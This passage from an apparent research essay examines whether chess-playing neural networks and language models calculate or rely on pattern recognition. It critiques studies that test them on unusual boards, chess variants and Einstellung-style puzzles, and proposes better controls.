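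A player that had memorized whole boards would have done much worse on the excluded puzzles. But most of these puzzles probably contain little that is new apart from the extra piece. The filter kept boards with a promoted queen if the original queen was gone, so the network had seen promoted queens, but never two queens on the same side. The puzzles also come from ordinary games and have the same forks, pins and mating patterns as other puzzles.

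### When many moves are equally good

On boards from games, agreement with Stockfish's first choice falls from 56.3% to about 30% when there are extra pieces. It hardly falls on puzzles from the same excluded class. The results differ because a puzzle has one good move, while a player with two queens may have dozens of winning moves, only one of which is Stockfish's first choice.

Agreement with Stockfish's labels is hard to interpret even on ordinary boards. When the team ran Stockfish 17 at depth 20 on 100 ordinary boards, it chose the same move as the dataset's Stockfish 16 label only 63 times, although it matched the published solution on 99.2% of first moves in puzzles from the excluded class. The network's 56.3% is therefore close to the rate at which two versions of Stockfish, a far stronger player, agree. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the boards with extra pieces,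 so we can't tell how much of the fall to 30% comes from worse moves.

A random player's expected score also varies from set to set. Stockfish could list three moves on only 819 of the 1,000 boards with extra pieces, because the others had fewer than three legal moves. It could list five on 653 boards and ten on 543. A player choosing legal moves at random would therefore match Stockfish's first choice on at least 14% of these boards, compared with at least 3% of the ordinary ones. On the knights-and-rooks boards, White typically has about 60 legal moves, so a random player would match the first choice about 1.7% of the time and one of the first ten about 17% of the time. The network's scores of 2.0% and 13.8% are close to chance. They don't necessarily mean it failed completely, because White has so much extra material that most legal moves keep the win. A network that chose arbitrarily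 among winning moves would get the same score.

The starting positions have the opposite problem. There are at most 20 legal moves, and both players usually choose one of the 12 that advance a pawn two squares or move a knight. Choosing randomly among those 12 would match one of Stockfish's top ten moves up to 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% means very little.

The team's move counts are more revealing. On the 959 Chess960 positions, the network advanced the queen's pawn or the c-pawn two squares 695 times. Stockfish did so only 267 times and spread its choices over many other pawns. If the network had ignored the arrangement of the pieces and kept its preferences, it would have agreed with Stockfish about 12% of the time. It agreed 22.7% of the time, so it does respond to the arrangement, but its opening habits from ordinary chess are still very strong. The counts don't show whether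 these habits weaken its play, since several first moves may be equally good.

A better measure is the loss in expected result:

*L* = *E*(best move) − *E*(move played), where *E* = P(win) + ½ P(draw)

ChessBench uses a formula to convert engine scores into win percentages. Under that formula, a move that cuts a lead from 12 pawns to 9 loses 2.3 percentage points, while a move that takes a player from equality to three pawns behind loses 25. Agreement counts both moves as wrong, and a measure in pawns counts them as equally bad. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* already uses the loss in win percentage to compare language models on identical positions under two sets of rules.

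Pleiss and colleagues object that win probabilities hide differences in the quality of play in positions that are already decided, because they hardly change there. This is true, but such positions are poor tests of calculation anyway. To detect them, the experimenter can have a random player move on the same boards, and then report the network's score as 1 − *L*(network) / *L*(random). A score of 0 means that the network plays no better than chance, and 1 means that it loses no win probability. If even the random player loses almost nothing, as may happen in positions with fifteen knights, the set can't measure move quality and the experimenter should replace it with forced mates.

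Stockfish's own neural network may also evaluate strange positions incorrectly. Proven mates avoid this problem, and so do endgame tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces.

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the version of the study at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is more cautious than the preprint. It describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited. The single-position results support the claim about rule-following well. The claim about strategic reasoning relies more on full games of chess variants, because the way agreement was measured could explain most of the low agreement scores.

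### Language models on openings and random boards

The training data of large language models is secret, so Pleiss and colleagues graded positions by how close they probably are to it. They made three sets of 500 positions. The familiar set consists of opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the master database. For the intermediate set, a program played ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position and kept the resulting positions that weren't in the database. For the random set, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

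Each model received the position as a line of text and had to return one move. The team measured centipawn loss, the drop in Stockfish's evaluation after the move, up to a maximum of 1,000. In the fall of 2025, they tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT models and ran the newest, GPT-5, with both minimal and moderate reasoning. A model answers almost at once with minimal reasoning, but with moderate reasoning it writes thousands of words first, so it is no longer comparable with a network that chooses its move in a single pass.

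| Model | Legal moves: familiar / intermediate / random | Average centipawn loss of the legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% / 17.6% / 4.2% | 54 / 394 / 749 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% / 72.0% / 32.4% | 36 / 325 / 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% / 79.0% / 35.0% | 26 / 292 / 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% / 100% / 87.6% | 9 / 70 / 186 |

In March 2026, the team added Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% on familiar positions to 8.2% on intermediate ones and 51.6% on random ones. Claude's rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and 72.0%, though part of this increase comes from a limit on answer length. Claude reached the limit on 200 of the 500 random boards, usually without naming a legal move. Excluding those 200 answers, its rate on random boards was 54.3%.

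All of these models are now outdated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have announced stronger models since the team collected its data. The results still illustrate the method, but they don't measure how well current language models play on strange boards. The same goes for the paper's finding that progress on random boards was slowing, which rests on three models from one company.

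The paper treats the illegal moves as its strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A player who has learned them should need more time on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. But random placement also changes which rules matter. The side to move is in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and must respond to the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 played an illegal move on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check and on only 0.9% of the others. So nearly all of its apparent trouble with unfamiliar boards came from checks. The weaker models get worse even without checks. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves on boards without a check rose from 32.7% in the intermediate set to 51.7% in the random set.

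The text format may add to the difficulty. Language models divide text into chunks that reflect how often strings occur, so they may split an unusual board into unusual chunks. The team tested two ways of writing the answer but only one way of describing the board. Chess networks that receive the board square by square don't have this splitting problem.

Centipawn loss is even harder to interpret, because mistakes lose more centipawns on open, unbalanced boards. Leela, with two seconds of search per move, lost an average of 3.9 centipawns on familiar positions and 53.7 on random ones, nearly 14 times as much. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 16 times as much on random positions, counting each illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The paper proposes this ratio as a measure of how badly a player generalizes. By that measure Leela, which certainly searches, did about as badly as GPT-5 answering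 at once, even though Leela's moves were far better on every set of positions.

The paper also concludes that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorized knowledge, based on the improvement per 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). This was 22.5% on familiar positions and 3.8% on random ones. But GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on each familiar board and 17,000 on each random one. Even if it had played every random board perfectly, a 100% improvement spread over 17,000 tokens would be 5.9% per 1,000. The measure would therefore have favored familiar positions however well GPT-5 played the random ones. The total improvement was 77% on familiar, 85% on intermediate and 65% on random boards, so reasoning helped a great deal on all three.

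### A small network with a narrow diet

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) examines chess-trained language models from other researchers, who took high puzzle scores as a sign that the models understood the game. Tang trained a much smaller, 25-million-parameter model, KinGPT, only on positions and their best moves. The main test used 300 mate-in-one to mate-in-three puzzles, which give the solver 600 positions to play.

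| Model | Training positions | Legal moves | Best move found |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 13.3 million from Lichess puzzles | 98.5% | 81.7% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 54,681 from games between versions of Stockfish | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| KinGPT, both | 13.4 million | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| ChessGPT, 3 billion parameters | Chess games, puzzles, annotations and websites | 83.7% | 27.9% |

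On a wider range of puzzle themes, the combined version of KinGPT found 70.3% of first moves. Tang gives 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2026 that writes out its reasoning, though C1-4B's developers reported an average of 48.1%. Tang couldn't run C1-4B because its weights weren't public, so the two models' scores come from different samples of puzzles. ChessGPT, from 2023, is long out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

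Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the larger models' scores. The result shows that a high puzzle score requires neither a large model nor any ability outside chess puzzles. But it doesn't show how KinGPT finds its moves, let alone how the larger models do. A small network that had learned to follow short forced lines would also beat a general language model. Tang removed only exact matches between training and test positions, so many test puzzles probably closely resemble some of the 13 million training puzzles.

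The version trained only on engine games failed, as a network that relies on recognition would when test positions differ from its training positions. But too little data could explain the failure just as well. This version had about 1/244 as many training positions as the puzzle version, and its training must have gone over each one thousands of times. It played a legal move in only 28.3% of the test positions, so it had hardly learned the rules. Training another copy on 54,681 puzzles and testing it on the same 300 mates would distinguish between the two explanations. If that copy also failed, the cause would be too little data.

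Small changes in the wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Tang kept the positions the same but added a sentence giving the evaluation of each one, the share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA, a general 3-billion-parameter model, and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, a similar model. A language model's failure on strange positions may therefore come partly from the wording of the prompt.

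### Attaching search to the same network

If a network solved 90% of ordinary mates in three but only 60% of equally long mates on strange boards, the gap would not show that it recognizes patterns instead of calculating. A player that calculates also needs to judge which moves deserve attention and how good the resulting positions are, and it may have learned both from ordinary chess. If those judgments fail on strange boards, a player that really searches would also solve fewer of the mates.

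The formula that AlphaZero uses for its search makes the problem clear. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *C* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average evaluation found after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the policy's probability for it, *n*(*a*) is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *C* controls how much the search explores. Suppose two moves have the same average evaluation, and the policy gives the first a probability of 50% and the second 0.1%. The search will try the first move about 500 times before it tries the second. With 400 simulations, the search might never try a strange winning move if the policy gives it a very low probability.

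A simple control is to attach a search program to the same network and test the combination on the same positions. If it solves 98% of the ordinary mates and 96% of the strange ones, the network's judgments are good enough to guide a search on either kind of board. The network's drop from 90% to 60% in a single pass is then reasonable evidence that it wasn't calculating the mating lines itself. If the combination also falls sharply on strange boards, say to 65%, poor judgment could explain both failures, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the network calculates in a single pass.

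A successful recovery may be partly due to the search program, which has the rules built in, generates only legal moves and detects every checkmate. It might solve a mate in two with no help from the network. The experimenter should also run the search with a blank network that gives every legal move the same probability and every position the same evaluation. If recovery is just as good with the blank network, the puzzles are too short for this control. The search should be limited to a few hundred simulations so that the network's guidance makes a difference.

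Replacing the network's outputs one at a time would help locate a failure. If the search does better with equal move probabilities than with the policy's, the policy was steering it away from the right moves. If it does better when an engine evaluates the positions, the value head's evaluations were at fault. Forced mates are again the best test positions, because the search depends less on evaluations along the way.

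Nobody seems to have run this control on a searchless chess network with ordinary and novel positions side by side. Mészáros and colleagues' network has a policy but no value head, so adding a standard search would require training a second network on the same filtered data. Pleiss and colleagues tested Leela on their random boards, but only with search. Running Leela's policy alone on the same 1,500 positions would provide the missing results without search, although positions from openings and random boards aren't matched for difficulty.

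The closest published evidence is in *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), which tested AlphaZero on two small sets of positions that people had collected or composed to confuse engines. The first set contains puzzles with long solutions. The second contains fortresses, in which the weaker side holds a draw because the stronger side can't break through, and positions related to a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. AlphaZero ran a million simulations per move, far more than in the control proposed here, and solved 11.8% of the first set and 3.6% of the second.

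The team then retrained AlphaZero, letting some of its self-play games start from these positions without giving it the solutions. With the same amount of search, it solved 76.5% of the puzzles and 96.2% of the fortress and Penrose positions. In the original Penrose position, White draws by moving the king to a light square and loses with anything else. Before retraining, AlphaZero's value head predicted a win for White and the search predicted a loss. After retraining, both correctly predicted a draw after the right moves.

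AlphaZero certainly searches, so failure on unfamiliar positions can't by itself show that a player doesn't search. These positions are extreme, though, because people chose them for defeating engines, and a fortress may hold for longer than any search can follow. Search can probably make up for unfamiliarity much more easily in ordinary tactics with an extra piece on the board. Experience can also replace search, since the retrained value head judged the Penrose position correctly in a single pass after training on it. That knowledge was fairly narrow. After training on a random part of the second set, AlphaZero solved 88.2% of the rest, but when it was trained on one Penrose position and tested on the other, its solve rate was 11.8%.

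A much smaller game gives a similar result. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) trained AlphaZero on a board with one blocked square. AlphaZero won all 100 games against a perfect player on that board and lost all 100 on a changed one. Search alone only partly made up for the narrow training. With 1,000 simulations per move, AlphaZero won 364 of 490 games across all positions of the blocked square, while perfect play won all 490. Training with the blocked square in two or three places was enough for perfect play on the changed board.

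### Making the new feature matter

Success on new positions also needs a control. In the running example, suppose the piece covering g8 is a light-squared bishop, and the experimenter adds a second light-squared bishop in a far corner. The board now belongs to the class that Mészáros and colleagues excluded, but the combination is unchanged. A network that recognizes the arrangement around the king will play the knight to g6 and appear to generalize.

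Adding an extra piece, such as a second light-squared bishop, makes a better test if the winning line depends on that piece. For example, one bishop could cover g8 while the other guards a square that the king would otherwise reach after a rook check. The experimenter could build three versions of each puzzle with mates of the same length: one with no extra piece, one with an extra piece that plays no part in the mate, and one with an extra piece that the mate requires. A drop in performance from the first version to the second would mean that the unusual position disturbs the network. A further drop on the third would mean that the network has trouble using the extra piece in a line.

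Equal scores on all three versions would rule out copying whole positions and make dependence on a few fixed arrangements unlikely, but the network could still be recognizing smaller patterns. It may have learned separately that bishops guard diagonals, that a king with no safe square is in danger and that a rook check on an open file can be mate. It could then combine these patterns on a board it has never seen, just as Mészáros and colleagues' network moved fifteen knights legally after seeing at most two per side. Combining patterns should differ more from following a line as the line gets longer, because each move changes which squares are guarded. It would therefore help to build the three versions for mates in two and in four, and to run the search-attached control on both. If the network alone uses the extra piece well only in the short mates, but the network with search uses it well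 in both, the single pass probably combines familiar features near the start of the line without following it to the end.

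## Testing on chess variants and changed goals

Adding an extra bishop makes a board unfamiliar without changing the rules or the goal of the game. Chess variants can change where the pieces start, what counts as a win, whether the opponent resists, or how the pieces move. What we can conclude about calculation from a network's failure depends on which of these has changed.

Chess960, also known as Fischer random chess, shuffles the starting position. This changes where castling begins, but the pieces otherwise move as usual and the goal is still checkmate. Memorized openings become useless, though sequences that force checkmate still work.

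In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate. Black has the usual army but wins by capturing everything White has. The variant therefore changes White's material and Black's goal.

A helpmate is a problem in which Black cooperates with White to get the black king checkmated. In the running example, the knight check on g6 works because Black has to take the knight. If the black king could step aside instead, the combination would fail in ordinary chess. In a helpmate, Black would still take the knight, which opens the h-file.

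Other changes affect how the pieces move. If knights and bishops swapped moves, a knight on g6 would no longer attack the king on h8, and the combination wouldn't begin. A search program would need a new move generator (the code that lists the legal moves) before it could play this game.

### Chess960 against bots, engines and people

Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters, at Chess960 on Lichess. Against bots, it had a blitz rating of 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. On a single scale, a gap of 515 points would give the stronger player an expected score of 95%. But Lichess rates variants separately, so part of the gap may come from a different group of opponents.

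Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the shuffled positions are too different from the training data for their models to handle, but they tested only the smallest network in Chess960. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to the 270-million-parameter network, which Ruoss and colleagues didn't test in Chess960.

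Mészáros and colleagues tested their own 270-million-parameter network in full games on Lichess and in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Each pair of players met 100 times. For Horde, the team used Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. The Lichess figures for standard chess come from bullet games, which are very fast.

| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
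|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 | 1178 ± 68 |
| Lichess players it outranks | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of its Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |
| Place among six in the engine tournament | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Score in the engine tournament | 61% | 36% | 15% |

Judging by the Lichess ratings, the network plays Chess960 as well as standard chess. In the tournaments, however, its rating falls from about 105 points above the average of the five engines in standard chess to about 130 below it in Chess960.

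The two results can both be right because a rating only compares a player with its opponents. If the network and the people it meets all play 300 points worse without familiar openings, the network's rating stays the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this happened on Lichess, since humans rely heavily on memorized openings and familiar patterns. Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position, so its play weakens much less and the network's decline shows in games against it. The large drop that Ruoss and colleagues found against bots fits this explanation.

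The Lichess data aren't clean enough to confirm it, though. The network played mostly bots in standard chess and mostly humans in Chess960. It also scored 30% in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041, while a player rated 1571 would expect about 6% against a single opponent with that rating. The opponents probably varied widely in strength, which makes both the average and the rating hard to interpret.

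The tournaments are easier to interpret, but they don't test opening play. Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, and the standard games began from established openings. So the network's decline must come from later play, perhaps because pieces still stood on unusual squares. Stockfish's stability may not come from search alone if its evaluation network learned from shuffled starting positions.

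Illegal moves could also explain part of the decline. The network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. If an illegal move forfeits the game and a game lasts 40 moves, the network would forfeit about 3% of its standard games and 23% of its Chess960 games. The extra forfeits alone would reduce a score of 61% to about 49%, which is roughly half of the observed drop. Ruoss and colleagues' program restricts the network to legal moves, so the drop they found must have other causes.

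A drop in full-game strength in Chess960, even without confounds, would be weak evidence about calculation, because most decisions in a game are quiet ones about where to put pieces. A player can get those wrong and still calculate forced lines perfectly. A more informative test would compare a network's accuracy on forced mates from Chess960 games with its accuracy on equally long mates from standard games. If the network calculates, its accuracy should fall much less on these mates than in quiet positions.

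### Horde and the habit of capturing

The network won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and 45 of its 250 as Black, and 32 of these 76 wins came against the weakest engine. (The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins as Black, but in its results table 76 is the total for both colors.)

Mészáros and colleagues say that, as Black, the network learns that capturing pieces is advantageous. They note that it does better as Black, with the new goal, than as White, with the 36 pawns. But when the engines played each other, Black won 613 of 1,000 games, which suggests that Black is the easier side. The network's difference between the two sides, 18% compared with 12.4%, has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so it could be chance.

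The network also can't have learned anything from these games, because its parameters were fixed before they began. It presumably learned to take undefended pieces in ordinary chess, where this is nearly always a good idea. The same habit also helps Black achieve its new goal in Horde, so it can explain the results without any adaptation to the variant.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations with positions in which the old habit and the new goal call for different moves. Suppose White has only two pawns left in a game of Horde, one protecting the other. Black can take the protected pawn with the queen, and if the other pawn recaptures, a black rook takes it and wins the game. Suppose also that every slower plan lets a pawn promote. Giving up a queen for two pawns is normally a bad trade in ordinary chess, so a player that only favored safe captures would avoid it, while one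 that understood the goal of Horde would make it.

A version of the simple-rule player described earlier that looks only for captures would also help. If it won about as many games as Black as the network did, the network's wins as Black would need no further explanation. Both players should choose only among legal moves. In the tournament, 97.18% of the network's moves as Black and 94.74% of its moves as White were legal. At those rates, it would make 40 legal moves in a row in about 32% of its games as Black and 11% as White.

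### Learning to solve helpmates

Helpmates change the goal more cleanly than Horde because the pieces and the final checkmate stay the same. The difference is easiest to see in logical notation, where ∃ means "there is a move" and ∀ means "for every move". White has an ordinary mate in two if

∃*w*₁ ∀*b*₁ ∃*w*₂: checkmate

Here *w* stands for a white move and *b* for a black one. In a helpmate in two, Black usually moves first, and both sides look for the same ending:

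∃*b*₁ ∃*w*₁ ∃*b*₂ ∃*w*₂: checkmate

In a helpmate, Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. To make an ordinary mate-solving program solve helpmates, a programmer would mainly have to change it to check whether some Black reply leads to mate, instead of whether every reply does. Learned patterns are harder to convert because a multi-move pattern for ordinary chess includes the conditions that stop Black from escaping, and in a helpmate Black isn't trying to escape.

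This is why p.b., the skeptic from the earlier debate, suggested training Leela's network further (fine-tuning it) on helpmates. p.b. reasoned that the network should do much better if it has a general look-ahead algorithm than if it relies on patterns that are useless for helpmates. The obvious baseline is a network trained on helpmates from scratch.

Neither p.b. nor the look-ahead paper's author expected the experiment to settle the argument. p.b. thought the result would probably be hard to interpret. The paper's author expected Leela to learn faster than a network trained from scratch, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search. Leela's network has already learned how pieces move, which squares they guard and what a checkmate looks like. This knowledge helps with helpmates whether or not the network looks ahead.

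A better baseline would be a network that has this knowledge of the board but has never learned to choose moves. The experimenter could train it to list legal moves, mark attacked squares and recognize checkmates, then fine-tune it on the same helpmates. Suppose an untrained network needs a million helpmates to reach 50% accuracy, the board-trained network needs 100,000 and Leela needs 80,000. Leela learns more than twelve times as fast as the untrained network, but nearly all of its advantage comes from knowing the board. If Leela needed only 5,000, look-ahead would be a more plausible explanation, although some of Leela's mating patterns might also carry over.

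Slow learning wouldn't rule out look-ahead either. Leela's training encourages it to consider only Black's strongest replies, but helpmates depend on moves that no sensible opponent would play. There are also far more lines to consider, because no threat or check narrows Black's choice. With 30 legal moves per turn, a helpmate in two contains 30⁴ = 810,000 lines. A network that could follow a forced line might still fail to identify which moves to examine first.

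The test would be more useful if the experimenter fine-tuned the network only on helpmates in one and two, then tested it on helpmates in three. A network that had learned to follow cooperative lines should carry over some of its skill to the longer problems, while one that had learned a new stock of short patterns should have much more trouble.

### Changed rules for language models

One advantage of testing language models this way is that the experimenter can explain the new rules in the prompt. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary tasks with "counterfactual" versions, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both if they are equally hard. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models of the time mostly beat chance on the changed versions but did consistently worse than on the originals.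 These models are long outdated, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

For chess, the team swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. A knight that starts on g1 can jump to f3, but one that starts on f1 can't, so some familiar openings become illegal. The change is closer to Chess960 than to a new rule of movement. The task tests whether a model can keep track of the board, not whether it can find a good move.

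The most useful part of Wu and colleagues' design is a question about where the knights and bishops start, which they call a comprehension check. A model that gets this wrong may be answering every question as if it were about the ordinary game, in which case its other mistakes don't show how well it can reason under the new conditions. Passing the check isn't enough, though, since a model can state the new starting squares correctly and still go back to treating the game as ordinary chess a few moves later.

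Recent work has mostly changed something other than the rules. Pleiss and colleagues made the positions less familiar, while *RetroChessBench* (2026) changes the task to reconstructing and proving how a game reached a given position. The closest successor is the study mentioned earlier that compares ordinary and atomic chess on identical positions. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the capturing piece and every neighboring piece except pawns, and a player whose king is destroyed loses.

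Using identical positions is important because strange boards hurt play on their own. Pleiss and colleagues found that, without extended reasoning, language models did no better than random play on their random boards, even under ordinary rules. An experimenter who changed the rules and the boards together couldn't tell which change caused a failure.

### When the network never receives the new rules

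A chess network usually has no input for specifying a new rule. The ChessBench transformers receive the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters, but nothing that identifies the variant or its goal. Even a network that searched perfectly for ordinary checkmates would therefore fail these tests about as badly as one that had never calculated anything. As Black in Horde, it would have no white king to attack, and if knights and bishops swapped moves, it would calculate lines that can't occur.

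The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely failure is under one explanation than under the other:

P(failure | recognition) / P(failure | calculation)

If a network that relies on pattern recognition would fail a test 99% of the time and one that calculates would fail it 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.04, so a failure is very weak evidence that a network doesn't calculate. A person who played Horde believing it was ordinary chess would also do badly, but that wouldn't show that they can't calculate.

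This objection mostly doesn't apply to Chess960. Apart from castling, the familiar rules still hold, so the board contains everything a player needs to calculate. The same is true for White in Horde, who has strange material but still needs to give checkmate. Failures in these cases are stronger evidence against calculation than failures as Black in Horde, on helpmates without retraining, or under changed rules of movement. They may still occur because the positions are unfamiliar, especially if the network misjudges which moves deserve attention.

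### A fairer test

A fair test has to give the network the new rule and then check separately that the network can use it. One way is to train a network on several variants, with an extra input that specifies the current rules and goal. The experimenter could include two movement rules and two goals but leave one of the four combinations out of training, so that the network has been trained on each rule and each goal but never on that combination.

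The experimenter could add such an input to an existing network and retrain it briefly. King of the Hill, a variant in which a player also wins by moving the king to one of the four center squares, would be a good choice. The pieces move as usual, so any look-ahead that depends on ordinary movement could still work. Changing how knights move would be a harder test, because a network might have learned to follow lines in a way that only works with ordinary knights.

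The retraining should cover only wins in one move, along with similar positions in which the king can't safely reach the center. Ordinary chess positions, marked as such, would keep the network from forgetting its old skills. The experimenter would then run two tests:

- **Comprehension:** the network has to find immediate wins in new positions and choose legal moves. If it fails, the test stops there.
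- **Look-ahead:** the network has to find the first move of forced wins in two, three and four moves, none of which appeared in the retraining.

A network that can follow lines has already learned the necessary steps and only has to apply them to a new goal, such as marching the king to the center. A network that relies on multi-move patterns has learned many for checkmate but few for this goal, so it should do well on immediate wins and much worse on longer ones. Some ordinary patterns would still help, such as those for driving away a piece that guards a square, so the experimenter should also include wins that depend on moves with no obvious purpose in ordinary chess.

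The test also needs a searching reference player, as it does on unfamiliar boards. Here, that player is a network retrained on the same positions and combined with a tree search programmed with the new goal. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) offers a model for part of this design. In its experiments on variants of nine games, one player used tree search with a network trained on a different variant, and its opponent used tree search with a network trained on the variant being played. Because both players searched, the results mainly reflect how well the transferred network guided the search. Running both networks without search as well would show how much each depends on it.

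Suppose the retrained network finds 98% of the immediate wins under the new goal, and the searching reference player finds 95% of the wins in three. If the network alone finds 90% of ordinary mates in three but only 15% of the new wins in three, its skill with mates probably doesn't come from a general procedure that it can apply to other goals. If it finds 70% of the new wins, general look-ahead is much more plausible. If the searching player had instead found only 20% of them, the retraining was probably too short or too narrow, and the network's failure would be weak evidence about whether it looks ahead.

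Even the result of 15% would not rule out a narrower kind of look-ahead, in which a network might follow lines of checks and captures toward checkmate but no others. To test for this, the experimenter has to use positions from ordinary chess in which a familiar attack fails for a reason that appears only several moves later.

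## Testing on positions where the familiar move is wrong

Psychologists tested people on positions of this kind long before anyone tested networks. They were studying the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiment, in which volunteers measured out amounts of water with three jugs. After several problems that needed the same long method, most kept using it on a problem with a much shorter solution. When only the short method worked, 64% failed to solve the problem, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practiced the long one.

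### Masters who miss a mate in three

In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) turned this into a chess experiment. The familiar solution they used was the smothered mate, which most players learn early. White sacrifices the queen next to the black king, a black rook has to take it, and the rook then blocks the king's last escape square while a knight gives mate.

In the test position, White's queen checks on e6 and the king goes to h8. The smothered mate then takes four more moves, for a mate in five. White can instead move the queen to h6 without giving check, which forces mate on the next move, for a mate in three. The control position differs only in that a black bishop stands on h5 instead of c6. From h5 it guards f7, the square the knight needs for the smothered mate, but the mate in three still works.

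The team asked players for the shortest win and gave them unlimited time. It showed the stronger players the control position only if they had missed the shorter mate in the first position.

| Players | Found the mate in three with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | – |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
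| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | – | 63% |
| 8 class B players | – | 13% |
| 8 class C players | – | 0% |

Each group from international master down did about as well when the smothered mate was available as players rated 600 points lower did when it wasn't. A player rated 600 points above an opponent normally has an expected score of 97%, so the effect is very large, though the groups were small.

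The players who missed the shorter mate had looked for it, searching for roughly eight or nine seconds after they saw the smothered mate, about as long as the players who found it. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later experiment in which candidate masters said they were looking for alternatives while their eyes stayed mostly on the squares of the smothered mate. Masters can calculate, so choosing the familiar solution doesn't show that a player can't calculate.

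### Why the first design doesn't suit Leela

Neither Leela nor the ChessBench transformers learned to prefer the faster of two mates, so a network that played the smothered mate would have made no mistake by the standards of its training. Both mates also begin with the same queen check, so scoring only the first move wouldn't distinguish them. The experimenter would have to start one move later.

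A second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues is closer to a suitable test for networks. In one of its problems, a familiar knight check wins a rook for a minor piece, while a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. Across four such problems, international masters and grandmasters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. But if winning the rook is already enough to win the game, choosing the knight check still barely lowers a network's chance of winning.

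The familiar move should therefore be a real mistake. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave four problems to 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players. Each problem had a familiar attack in one corner that didn't lead to mate. In the first problem, the familiar move was good but not best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. In the other three, it was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the club players avoided it every time. One of these three problems reused the smothered mate with a black bishop on h5 guarding f7.

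The comparison is between one problem and three, so some of the difference may come from the particular positions. Also, six of the 16 players who chose the good move hadn't ruled out that it led to mate, so they had misjudged the attack rather than just settled for it. Still, the blunder problems suit networks well, because a losing move lowers the expected result however the network learned, and the experts' perfect record shows that players who can calculate are able to reject such moves.

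### Building a minimal pair

To build a minimal pair around a known combination, the experimenter adds or moves one piece so that the combination fails and another move becomes best. The two positions should be alike in everything else that might influence the network's choice of move, such as material, the number of checks available and the length of the winning line.

We can turn the running example into such a pair. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and N stands for a knight. It is White's move.

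```
8  . r . . . . . k
7  . p . . . . p p
6  n . . . . . . .
5  b . . . . . . .
4  . . . R . N . .
3  . B . R . . P .
2  . q . . . P . P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has a queen against a rook, so White needs a forced win. There are two natural tries, and both begin with a check.

In Position A, the black bishop is on a5. White's knight moves to g6 with check. The king can't move, because White's bishop on b3 covers g8 and Black's own pawns occupy g7 and h7. Black must therefore take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, and this is mate because the king still has no safe square and no black piece can take the rook or block on h5, h6 or h7.

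The other try is a rook check on d8. It fails because Black's rook on b8 and bishop on a5 both guard that square. If the black rook takes and White's second rook recaptures, the bishop takes that rook, and White has lost both rooks for one.

**In position B with the same bishop on c1**, White plays the knight check, the pawn captures, and the bishop answers the rook check on h4 by blocking on h6. White has lost a knight and has no mate. Switching to the check on d8 no longer helps, because the h7 pawn has moved and the king can escape to h7.

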